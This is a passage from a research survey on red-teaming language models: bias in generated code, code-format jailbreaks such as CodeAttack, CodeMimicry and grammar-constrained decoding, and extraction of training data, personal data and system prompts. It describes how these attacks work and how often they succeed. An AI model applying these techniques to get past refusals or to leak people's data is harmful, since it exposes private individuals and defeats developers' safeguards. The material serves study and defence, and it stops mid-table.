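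Some models also learned to refuse openly biased requests for code. In a bachelor's thesis, *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Code*, Deatc (2024) put 40 such requests to eight models. Google's CodeGemma responded harmlessly to 97.5% of them and a model from Mistral to 67.5%. It is therefore more useful to test what models write when nobody asks for prejudice.

### Running the same function twice

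Code has one advantage over prose here, which is that a tester can run it. Suppose a model has written 200 functions that decide whether to interview a job applicant. The tester runs each one on an applicant with a physics degree and six years' experience, first with gender set to female and then to male, and changes nothing else. If 26 functions return a different decision, the score is

$$\frac{N_{\text{biased}}}{N} = \frac{26}{200} = 13\%.$$

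With 200 functions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

A function might use gender only for people under 30, so testing one pair of applicants could miss the bias. Researchers therefore run each function on many combinations of the other inputs. Studies differ on how many decisions must change before a function counts as biased.

The test can't detect stand-ins for gender, so a function that never reads gender but takes points off for career breaks will pass. The test can also flag reasonable code if the researchers' list of protected attributes is too broad. Some of the studies below count education as protected, so a hiring function that prefers applicants with a degree would count as biased. These studies' results for gender and race are easier to interpret than their totals.

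### Social bias in generated code, 2023 to 2026

The earliest of these studies, *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023), gave models unfinished functions to complete and found more bias in larger models. However, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* that the function names were loaded. One was for picking out disgusting people by ethnicity. The objection to Piantadosi's question fully applies here too.

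Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They had GPT-4 propose 3,000 programming tasks about income, employment and health insurance, then removed duplicates, irrelevant tasks and wording that could induce bias, which left 334 tasks. Each prompt listed personal attributes that the model could use or ignore. The function the model wrote counted as biased if changing only one protected attribute altered its output for at least one combination of the others.

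The share of functions with gender bias ranged from 13.5% for a code model based on Google's PaLM 2 to 49.1% for Claude Instant, with GPT-4 at 38.9%. For race, no model exceeded 3%. When GPT-4 attempted each task five times, it wrote at least one gender-biased function for 74.6% of the tasks, but all five were biased for only 9.6%. This looks more like a loose tendency to use whatever attributes are provided than a fixed preference, though the score doesn't record which gender each function favoured.

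*Bias Unveiled* (2024) introduced a similar testing tool. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) extended that work to 343 neutrally worded tasks. Each task gave the model a description of a person containing both relevant and sensitive facts, and asked for a function that would, for example, select people suited to journalism. Between 28.3% and 60.6% of functions were biased on at least one of seven attributes, which included education and employment status. For gender alone, the range was 5.3% to 20.9%.

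Rabbi and colleagues also measured which groups the biased functions favoured. On race, functions from GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favour Black people, those from Google's code model white people, those from CodeLlama Asian people, and those from Claude 3 Haiku Hispanic and Asian people. If the models only reproduced society's usual prejudices, their functions should have favoured the same groups. Rabbi and colleagues attributed the differences to each model's training.

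The totals also depended on how randomly the model picked its tokens. At the least random setting, CodeLlama's total rose from 28.5% to 65.2%, while the total for Google's model fell from 40.1% to 19.4%. A ranking of models at one setting could therefore be reversed at another.

The best evidence on whether the question supplies the premise comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, June 2026), which varied how much choice the prompt gave GPT-4o. The researchers collected 100 functions for each combination of prompt and dataset, and ran them on real records of loan applicants, US census respondents and criminal defendants. They counted a function as biased if changing the protected attribute altered the decision for more than about 10% of people, a more lenient rule than Huang and colleagues used.

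| Instruction to GPT-4o | Credit risk, sex | Income, sex | Reoffending, sex | Reoffending, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every listed attribute | 62% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Choose from the list | 21% | 78% | 74% | 7% |
| First say what the task needs, then choose | 1% | 36% | 58% | 80% |
| The same, after learning that the attribute is protected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On credit risk, the objection holds up very well. Most of the bias disappeared when GPT-4o no longer had to use the applicant's sex, and nearly all of it disappeared when the model first considered what a lender needs to know. The objection holds up less well on the other datasets. GPT-4o still used sex in most of its income functions when it was free to leave it out. Asking it to think first made the bias much worse for race and reoffending, raising it from 7% to 80%, and Chen and colleagues have no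 specific explanation for the jump.

Part of the difference may come from the tasks. Predicting someone's income is a factual question, and men in the census data earned more on average, so a function that takes sex into account may be more accurate. The same function would be unfair if an employer used it to set salaries, but the test does not distinguish between these uses.

The bottom row shows that GPT-4o could leave protected attributes out once someone named them. Rabbi and colleagues found almost the opposite when they told models to think step by step and ensure fairness. The total for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 60.6% to 72.7%, and the total for Google's model from 40.1% to 55.5%. CodeLlama improved slightly. (Claude 3 Haiku's results for this instruction repeat, in every column, its results from a test without it, so they are probably a copying mistake.)

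The wording may explain the conflict. Rabbi and colleagues asked for fairness in general, whereas Chen and colleagues named the attribute to be careful with. Huang and colleagues also named the protected attributes, and GPT-4's total fell from 59.9% to 36.2%. It fell to 10.5% when they showed the model the results of running its own function. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so the wording may not be the only cause.

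Both readings of Piantadosi's function are partly right. The wording of the prompt has a large effect, and a tester who forces a model to use sex as an input will greatly overstate how often it would choose to. But models also wrote biased functions when the prompt was neutral and they could choose their inputs. The idea that refusals were hiding this bias has much less support, since the tests used ordinary programming requests that gave the model no reason to refuse.

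None of these results comes from a current model. The two 2026 papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, CodeLlama, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and others of similar age, so today's rates could be much lower. The newer *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) instead tests whether a user's stated identity changes the code a model writes for purely technical problems, where the code doesn't need to mention people.

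### Requests refused in prose and answered in code

A different experiment takes a request that the assistant would refuse, such as a request for instructions for a crime, and rewrites it as a programming task. The answer may still consist of ordinary sentences inside a program. The harm comes from the content of the answer rather than from the code format.

*CodeAttack*, from 2024, tested the hypothesis that safety training in ordinary language would not carry over to code, a case of mismatched generalisation. The researchers put 520 harmful requests to eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and used GPT-4 to score the answers. They reported a success rate above 80%, but that figure takes the best of three versions of the method for each model. The versions averaged 51%, 68% and 78%. The researchers compared the method with five other attacks, so the comparison can't show how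 much the code format raised the success rate over that of the plain requests.

Results varied a lot with details of the code. Switching to a less common programming language raised the success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%. The version furthest from ordinary language worked best on GPT-4 but less well on some weaker models, which misread the task.

This method has since lost most of its effectiveness. In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) retested it in September 2026 on eight models from 2024 and 2025, and its average success rate was 28%. It succeeded on 6% of requests to the chat version of GPT-5 and 4% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

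Liang and colleagues argue that the underlying weakness remains. They hypothesize that models' coding ability has improved faster than their safety training in code. In their method, *CodeMimicry*, a second model writes an unfinished program around each harmful request and revises it after each failure, up to five times. On 50 requests, the method succeeded 75.5% of the time at the first attempt and 96.25% within five. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, 90%. The best of ten rival methods averaged 85%.

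Those numbers are strong evidence that the attack works on these models, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis. The program was only part of the prompt, and Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with the other parts changed or removed. The full prompt succeeded 90% of the time and the program alone 36%. When they removed only the wording that discouraged refusals, success fell to 32%, so most of the effect on GPT-4o depended on that wording. This fits competing objectives better than a gap in coverage.

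The remaining 36% is still high. In the 2025 experiment that searched for role-play characters, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 3.7% of plain requests from the same collection, although with a different judge. But *CodeMimicry* and *CodeAttack* disguise the request as well as changing the form of the answer, so the gap can't be attributed to the form alone.

Liang and colleagues also examined activations inside Llama 3 8B. Unlike the programs that failed as jailbreaks, those that succeeded produced activations much like those of harmless programs and did not activate the features linked to refusal. This fits the idea that the model doesn't represent the request as harmful when it is written as code. As with the evil Qwen model, though, the two groups of prompts differ in wording as well as outcome. Comparing the same request answered in code and in prose would be more convincing.

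### Taking away the option of refusing

In June 2026, Zhang, Lu and Li came much closer to such a comparison in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*. They sent each request twice with the same wording, changing only the kind of output the model could produce.

Many services let a developer require every reply to follow a fixed format, which is useful when another program has to read it. The software does this by removing any token that would break the format and rescaling the rest. If $A$ is the set of tokens that the format allows at some point, the new probability of an allowed token $v$ is

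$$P_A(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} P(u)}.$$

An English apology isn't valid code, so its probability becomes zero. What happens next depends on probabilities that hardly matter in normal use. Imagine two models that choose among whole replies in this way:

| Reply to a harmful request | Model C, normal | Model C, code only | Model D, normal | Model D, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in English | 97% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
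| Harmless program | 1% | 33% | 2.9% | 97% |
| Harmful program | 2% | 67% | 0.1% | 3% |

Both models refuse 97% of the time in conversation, so a test that counted only refusals would rate them equally safe. A developer who trains with a preference loss on English refusals could get either one.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on 502 requests for malicious code. The researchers ran five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters themselves and used commercial services for the other five, which included GPT-5 and two models from the Chinese company MiniMax. They used a judge model to determine whether each reply was harmful and, as a stricter test, whether the code performed the requested task.

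| Models and measure | Normal output | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, harmful reply | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| Commercial services, code fits the request | 11.0% | 36.6% |
| Run by the researchers, harmful reply | 54.9% | 81.8% |
| Run by the researchers, code fits the request | 36.6% | 54.6% |

This is the best evidence so far that some refusals depend on the model being able to answer in prose. The stricter figures are about half to two-thirds as high. The judge agreed with a human check on only 85% to 87% of 100 replies, but errors of that size could hardly produce an increase of 45 percentage points.

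GPT-5 and its smaller version gave harmful replies to roughly half of the requests, a lower rate than the other commercial models. They often responded with a program that did nothing. When the researchers ruled out that particular way of doing nothing, GPT-5's rate of harmful replies on one set of requests rose from 55% to 70%. The models had apparently learned a stock refusal in code, which is as easy to block as one in English.

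Zhang and colleagues' proposed fix is to teach the model a wider range of harmless answers. For each of 2,000 malicious requests, they trained the model to prefer an English refusal to harmless code, and harmless code to harmful code. The harmless code came from unrelated programs, so it had no fixed pattern. For comparison, they trained other copies only to prefer refusals to harmful code. The table shows the share of harmful replies when models could write only code.

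| Model | Before training | Ordinary refusal training | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

In the first model, refusal training barely carried over to answers given in code. In the other two, it carried over partly. The training had cut the first model's harmful replies in ordinary conversations from 28.4% to 5.4%, so someone who tested only those conversations would have thought it had worked.

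The repair also held up when another model had ten chances to adjust the format to defeat it, and the rate of harmful replies was between 4% and 13%. After the repair, the average score on two standard programming tests fell from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama, fell slightly for Qwen2.5-Coder and rose slightly for Qwen2.5. Another drawback is that if the model mistakes an innocent request for a harmful one while it can write only code, the user gets an unrelated program and no explanation.

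### When the program is the harm

All of Zhang and colleagues' requests were for malicious software, where the attacker wants a working program. This makes a successful attack easier to define, since the program either does the damage or doesn't. But deciding whether to refuse is harder, because the same program can have both legitimate and malicious uses. Code that encrypts every file in a folder, for example, might protect someone's backups or hold a company's records to ransom.

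RMCBench, a 2024 collection of requests for malicious code, has three levels. The first contains obviously malicious words, the second describes what the program should do without using those words, and the third adds a jailbreak template. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Smoke and Mirrors* RMCBench's surprising result that requests with a template succeeded less often than those without.

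Zhang and colleagues largely confirmed this on newer models. RMCBench's templates lowered the share of harmful replies for seven of the ten models they tested. The well-known "Do Anything Now" prompt lowered the average for the five commercial models from 22.0% to 13.8% across both sets of requests. One likely reason is that a familiar template makes a request easier to recognise as an attack, while a plain description of a program can pass for ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generic jailbreaks also reduce the quality of the answer, which matters more for a program than for an insult. Nikolić and colleagues measured a similar loss on maths problems.

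But the result partly depends on what counts as success. On the second set of requests, called MalwareBench, templates raised the share of GPT-5's replies containing code that fitted the request from 4% to 24%, with smaller rises for the other four commercial models. The plain requests in that set often got replies that the judge rated harmful but that didn't do what was asked. The result therefore doesn't show that templates make models safer in general.

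Ouyang and colleagues tested whether models miss a malicious purpose when it appears in background text accompanying an innocent programming instruction. Across seven models, nearly 80% of these requests for new programs were not refused, and close to 65% produced code that matched the malicious purpose. The researchers describe this as an improvement of more than 50% over requests that stated the purpose openly.

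The method worked less well on the commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Harmful replies rose from 22.0% to 40.0%, and replies with fitting code rose from 11.0% to 20.4%. Newer models may be better at detecting the purpose of a request, but the two studies used different models and judges, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

A hidden purpose is also a different problem from the security holes in Amazon's tournament, which were flaws in code that the programmer wanted to be safe. When the purpose is hidden, the attacker gets the code he wants, and the model has misidentified what it is for.

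### Telling the failures apart

A tester can't tell from a harmful program alone which of these failures produced it, but can find out by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed.

| Failure | What the tester changes | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Biased rule | A protected attribute in the function's input | The decision changes |
| Refusal tied to prose | The form of the answer | The model refuses in prose and complies in code |
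| Misjudged purpose | How openly the prompt states the purpose | The model complies only when the purpose is less obvious |

By this test, Piantadosi's demonstration may not belong in the first row, where people usually put it. His request was openly discriminatory. If ChatGPT would have rejected the same idea in conversation, the demonstration mainly showed that its refusal did not carry over to code. Huang, Rabbi and Chen used neutral tasks, which provide much better evidence of a biased rule.

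The repairs also differ. A request for a hiring function is legitimate, so the model has to learn to write a fair one rather than refuse. Zhang and colleagues' training deals with refusals tied to prose, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise a purpose that the prompt obscures. Training a model to refuse anything that might be malicious would catch more of those requests, but it would also block legitimate ones from people who write security tools for a living. The programming exercises that Zhang and colleagues used to check for side effects include no security work, so they can't show how often the repaired models would refuse such legitimate requests.

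## Experiments in extracting personal and confidential data

A phone number in a model's reply is harder to check than code, which a tester can run to see what it does, because nothing in the reply shows whether the number is real or where the model got it. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers could not easily verify much of what came back from the 916 attacks that sought personal data. Later researchers have mostly worked with text they could search, and their results depend heavily on what they searched and what they counted as a match.

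### Two definitions of memorisation

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues published *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, an experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2. They had it continue short snippets from the web and searched Google by hand for its output. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, roughly 0.00001% of the training text. Later researchers estimated that many models memorise about 1% of their training text, 100,000 times as much.

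The two figures measure different things. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define both. If $\text{Gen}(p)$ is the text that a model produces from a prompt $p$, then:

- A training passage $x$ is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt $p$ for which $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.
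- A passage $x$ is discoverably memorised if the training data contains $p$ followed by $x$, and $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.

Suppose a tennis club's web page gives Ana's name and then her phone number. A developer who has the page can enter the words before the number and see whether the model produces the number. An outsider has to get the number without having seen the page. The 1% figure comes from the first kind of test and the GPT-2 figure from the second.

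Weak attacks and the difficulty of checking output by hand could each have explained part of the gap. To find out, Nasr and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 method on nine models whose training text is public, so that software could check the output. Each model wrote a billion tokens, which contained between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct memorised sequences, depending on the model. The old attack had therefore been working far better than manual checks could show.

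The two definitions still identify different passages. In a sample of GPT-Neo 6B's training text, 5,010 sequences were discoverably memorised. Random prompting produced 1,799 of these (36%), along with 618 that the discoverability test had missed. The test may have missed some because it checked only the model's single most likely continuation.

Nasr and colleagues counted a match only if 50 consecutive tokens of output appeared word for word in the training text. They chose this length by comparing the training text with news articles written after it was collected. Apart from quotations, the two shared no run longer than 25 tokens, and the researchers doubled that to be safe. This threshold is much stricter than the 13-word rule that DeepMind used in 2022. It excludes nearly all coincidences, but a name and a phone number together are far shorter than 50 tokens, so a model that copied only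 those would not be counted as reproducing training data.

### ChatGPT's training data

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training text, so Nasr and colleagues checked the model's output against nine terabytes of public web text from four collections. They first asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to continue random snippets. It looked like the most private model in the study, because only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to a copied 50-token sequence. The rate was 0.031% even for the smallest tested model with secret training text, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

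The researchers then found a repetitive task that eventually made ChatGPT stop behaving as an assistant and produce text that resembled web pages. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. Copied text was about 150 times as common as before. With $200 of queries, the researchers collected over 10,000 distinct memorised examples, including poems, program code, a bitcoin address and contact details from people's email signatures. The longest example, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long.

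The researchers told OpenAI about the failure on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. As far as they knew, the failure didn't affect any other production model they had tested.

Nobody has fully explained why long repetition led ChatGPT to produce training data. During pretraining, developers join many documents together with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspect that long repetition has a similar effect, so the model stops responding as if it were in a conversation. In a small Llama model, the internal representations of repeated tokens did come to resemble that of the marker that begins a text. But that model did not go on to produce training data, so the idea explains at most why ChatGPT stopped conversing.

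The 10,000 examples were only a small part of what the model had memorised. A method from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next memorised output will be one nobody has seen yet:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of memorised outputs so far and $N_1$ the number that have occurred exactly once. A biologist who catches 100 butterflies, 93 of them the only one of their species, can expect to find many more species. ChatGPT had produced over 93% of its memorised strings just once, so further queries would probably have kept turning up new ones. Nasr and colleagues' formal estimate was at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, and they thought the true number was more likely in the hundreds of millions.

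The most useful experiment for testers was a follow-up in which the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had reproduced, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and asked ChatGPT to complete them. It completed 3.5% exactly and came close on another 4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, completed 75% exactly.

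A tester who had only the chat model would have concluded that it hadn't memorised over 90% of these passages, although it had already written every one of them. A refusal or a wrong answer is therefore no proof that the data is absent from the model. A developer can get a better answer by testing the model as it was before conversational training, but outsiders rarely have access to it. (The 75% says nothing about how much of its training text the sibling memorised overall, since the researchers had picked passages they knew to be memorised.)

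A role-play prompt can also get past the refusal. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a role-play jailbreak, added a made-up reply in which the assistant accepted it, and then asked for someone's email address. According to Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, this recovered addresses from the Enron emails. But role-play can only remove the refusal. If the model never learned the address, it will make one up when it complies, and the made-up address may be right because Enron's addresses mostly follow the pattern of first name, dot, last name.

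### Telling real data from invented data

Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for anything that looked like personal data and checked it against their web collection. They found memorised personal data in 16.9% of all the outputs they tested. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real data.

The first figure (16.9%) measures how often the attack exposes somebody's data, and the second (85.8%) measures how far an attacker can trust data that looks personal. Together they imply that about 19.7% of the 15,000 outputs (16.9 divided by 0.858), or roughly 2,950, seemed to contain personal data. About 2,540 of these contained real data, and 420 contained only data that was invented or that the search missed. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because all of the outputs came from the attack.

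The search missed some memorised text. When the researchers looked up 494 outputs on Google by hand, they found 150 on the web, while their own collection had matched only 70.

The 85.8% is unusually high. Of the distinct phone numbers that DeepMind's chatbot gave in 2022, only 17% were in its training text. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, found an even lower share. They tested seven models of up to 6 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection that includes the Enron emails, and listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that the models could have learned from them. If $E$ is the set of distinct items that a model produces and $G$ the set of real ones, then

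$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap G|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

GPT-Neo 1.3B produced an average of 1,632 distinct strings that looked like email addresses per run of 5,000 prompts, and 27 of them were real. Precision was 1.7% and recall was 0.03%. For phone numbers, 15 of 939 were real. The counts of real items are slightly low because a real address from outside the Enron emails would not have counted.

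The kind of prompt probably explains much of the difference. DeepMind's questions and the prompts used on GPT-Neo asked for contact details, and a model that doesn't know any will still write something in the right format. ChatGPT, which was not asked for personal data, reproduced stretches of documents, including any phone numbers in them. A method can also extract more real items simply by making a model write more personal data of every kind, as the internal directions found in early 2026 seem to have done.

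Larger models leaked more data. Given only an empty email form as a prompt, a model with 160 million parameters produced 6 real addresses per run, while a model from the same family with 1.4 billion parameters produced 263. Precision also rose, reaching 7.5% for the largest model, GPT-J 6B. GPT-J produced about as many real addresses from the empty form (374 per run) as from the first words of actual Enron emails (413 per run). The Enron text helped more with phone numbers, producing 180 per run compared with 76 for the empty form.

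Makhlouf and colleagues also counted how often each address occurred in the training text. The table combines all 63 of their runs.

| Occurrences in the training text | Addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

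An address in someone's email signature gets copied into every reply, so a few people account for most of the leaks. A phone number that appears on only one web page is less likely to leak, but DeepMind still found 72 real numbers that had appeared exactly once. Even a rate of one in 600 means many leaks when the training text contains millions of such items.

A match with a list of real items doesn't prove memorisation, however long the list is, because the model may have guessed the item. For example, a model given the name Jane Doe might guess jane.doe@enron.com, and that address might be on the list. The output exposes Jane's address even if it was a guess.

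One way to measure how much a model can guess is to run the same attack on similar data it never saw. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, trained LLaDA-8B further on 10,000 Enron messages, then tested it on snippets from those messages and from messages they had left out. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of only writing from left to right. Given the beginning and end of each snippet, it recovered 6.33% of the email addresses in messages it had trained on and 0.11% of those in the messages left out. For phone numbers, the figures were 4.56% and 0.05%.

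If guessing explained the leaks, the two rates would have been similar. But the comparison is between messages rather than people, so an Enron employee could have sent messages in both groups. The model might then have learned an address from one group and used it in the other, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

Wang and Asokan then hid only the personal data in the messages and gave LLaDA the rest of the text. It recovered 40.5% of the email addresses, compared with 1.4% before it had trained on the messages. If an organisation releases redacted records and a model trained on the originals, people could use the model to recover some of the redacted data.

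### Models trained on private records

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own records, such as past conversations with customers. Fine-tuning makes leaks easier to study because researchers can choose the training data and compare the model before and after.

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) took medical and legal questions from Reddit and added follow-up requests from invented people, such as editing an email to a doctor. They then tried to recover a given person's city, email address and date of birth. Because the people do not exist, a model can't have learned their details in pretraining, and any correct answers it gives before fine-tuning are guesses. The table shows how often the right answer was among 50 guesses when the attacker knew only the person's name.

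| Model and item | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, city | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, city | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, email address | 5.5% | 13.2% |

Half of Qwen's success with email addresses came from guessing, so the figure after fine-tuning would, on its own, have greatly overstated the leak. Furukawa and Oprea had already excluded people in New York and Los Angeles, the cities Qwen guessed for almost everyone. Fine-tuning still increased the leak, and the Gemini rows show that leakage also rose in a closed model that customers fine-tune through a paid service.

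An attacker who knew more did better. Qwen's rate for cities rose to 22.6% when the attacker had the person's whole record except the personal data. It rose almost as much, to 22.3%, when the attacker knew nothing about the person's case but could imitate the general subject and format of the training data.

The attack is harder than it may appear from the table. It needs the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, which ordinary chat users don't see, and 50 guesses are of limited use to someone who can't check them. With five guesses, Qwen's rate for email addresses was 4.6%.

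Repetition seems to matter less in fine-tuning than in pretraining. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared how often each piece of personal data occurred in the fine-tuning data with how often it could be extracted from a one-billion-parameter model, and calls frequency a poor predictor of extraction. Developers often train on a small dataset several times, so even an item that occurs once in the data may be repeated during training. That might explain the difference from the Enron table, but nobody has tested it directly.

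### Alignment data and whole books

Models can also reveal the examples that developers use in post-training, which are valuable to competitors. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such examples using the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Models usually first see these markers in post-training, so a model that starts writing from them tends to produce text like its post-training examples. In practice, only people who run an open model themselves can control the markers this way.

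The researchers had OLMo 2 13B, whose post-training data is public, write a million samples this way. When they compared the samples with that data by spelling, they found almost no matches. They then compared them using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and found at least ten times as many. In one case, OLMo reproduced an exam question and its worked solution but gave different incorrect options. The two versions were 70% alike by spelling, below the usual threshold of 90%, but scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity in meaning.

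A new 7-billion-parameter model trained on the extracted samples did about as well on most tests as one trained on the originals. It did much worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50% against 66%.

Matching by meaning suits exam questions but would be a poor way to count leaked phone numbers, because a number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else. Near misses can still be harmful, though. Wang and Asokan's model got 40.5% of the hidden email addresses exactly right and another 6.8% with at most two wrong tokens, which an attacker could correct by trying the few remaining possibilities.

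Long passages from books are the best evidence that recent commercial models still memorise text and can be made to reproduce it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. The score is the share of the book that appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

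| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The first jailbreak attempts on Claude and GPT-4.1 failed, and the researchers varied the wording until one worked. A test limited to ten tries would probably have found nothing. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter. Its 4.0% extraction figure therefore reflects where the refusal began, and the model may well have memorised much more.

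Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results. Harry Potter was also an extreme case, since most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

The experiment gives little evidence of how many phone numbers these models have memorised, because copies and excerpts of a famous novel appear all over the web, while a private person's number may appear once. The Enron table shows how much the number of appearances can matter. But the experiment shows that safeguards on commercial products in 2025 often hid memorised text without removing it. The method still worked on some of the four systems in December 2025.

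### System prompts and retrieved documents

Chat models can also leak confidential data that is in their current context rather than memorised. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched a chat version of its Bing search engine, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to print its system prompt, which included its internal code name, Sydney. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained much the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer. Microsoft later confirmed that the rules in the prompt were genuine.

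Outsiders can rarely confirm that a system prompt they have extracted is real. An assistant asked for its instructions may make up plausible ones, just as it may invent a phone number. If separate attempts with different wording produce the same long list of rules, that is fairly good evidence that the list is real, because a model is unlikely to invent it twice. Operators can get stronger evidence by planting a random string in their own system prompt and checking whether it appears in the output, much as the organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event did with a card number. The string exists nowhere else, so it can only have come from the context. The tester still has to look for translated and encoded versions of it.

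Many products also retrieve documents from a private database and place them in the model's context. An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular document is in the database, even without seeing it. If the database belongs to a cancer clinic, learning that it holds a person's record reveals a diagnosis.

Makhlouf and colleagues tested whether a chat system's replies reveal which documents are in its database, using Llama 2 7B Chat and four public question-and-answer datasets. They asked the system each question and measured how closely its reply matched the stored answer. They reported the results as AUC, the probability that a document in the database looks more like a member than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across the datasets. The measurements are noisy, since the same basic setup scored from 0.62 to 0.69 in different experiments. Llama may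 also have known many of the answers already, which would make stored and missing documents harder to tell apart. Private records might therefore be easier to detect.

Retrieval also affects memorised data. In November 2026 Khaderi and colleagues tested this in ten-turn conversations in which an attacker asked three models for Enron contact details. The models had been trained on the Enron emails, but their retrieval database held only Wikipedia articles, which contained none of those details. Any real details in the answers therefore came from memorised training data, unless the attacker had typed them in.

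The attacker often had, because each conversation opened with the first words of a real Enron email, addresses included. Khaderi and colleagues dealt with this through their counting rule. If $R_t$ is the set of real items in the model's reply at turn $t$, and $C_t$ is the set of real items in everything the model could read at that turn, then the new leaks are

$$R_t \setminus \left(R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_{t-1} \cup C_t\right).$$

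An item counts only if the model hasn't output it before and couldn't have copied it from the context. In the main experiment, this rule removed between 29% and 53% of all matches. Without it, a tester would have mistaken a large amount of copying for memorisation.

The table shows the average number of leaked items per conversation. When the history was cleared, the model received only the current message and any retrieved passages at each turn.

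| Model | Retrieval | Cleared history | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | off | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-J 6B | on | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | off | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | on | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia 12B | off | 1.87 | 1.57 |
| Pythia 12B | on | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Retrieval cut leaks by about three-quarters or more when the model had no access to earlier turns, but by only 26% to 38% when it had the full conversation history. Without the history, random Wikipedia passages of the same length gave at least 91% of the benefit, so the protection came mostly from adding text, whatever its content. Keeping just one previous turn raised leaks to about the same level as keeping the full history. An audit that sends single questions to a product with retrieval could therefore miss most of the leaks that would occur in a conversation.

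Some of these leaks may be lucky guesses, because a longer history shows the model more names. With retrieval and full history, 42% to 54% of the counted addresses could be put together from words in the conversation. When Khaderi and colleagues excluded such addresses, the models still leaked 3.6 to 4.4 times as much with full history as with cleared history. A bigger limitation is that none of the three models was a chat assistant, so none could refuse. The experiment needed models with public training data, which rules out nearly all commercial ones.

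### Personal data in visible reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to users or store it in logs. An assistant could keep a card number out of its answer but repeat it in the reasoning.

In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (March 2026), Ahrend, Eder and colleagues put eleven types of invented personal data, from names to credit card numbers, into the prompts of six models and told the models not to repeat it. They then asked for each type 100 times, either plainly or with a request to reason step by step, and counted a leak if the data appeared in either the reasoning or the answer.

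| Model | Plain request | Step-by-step request |
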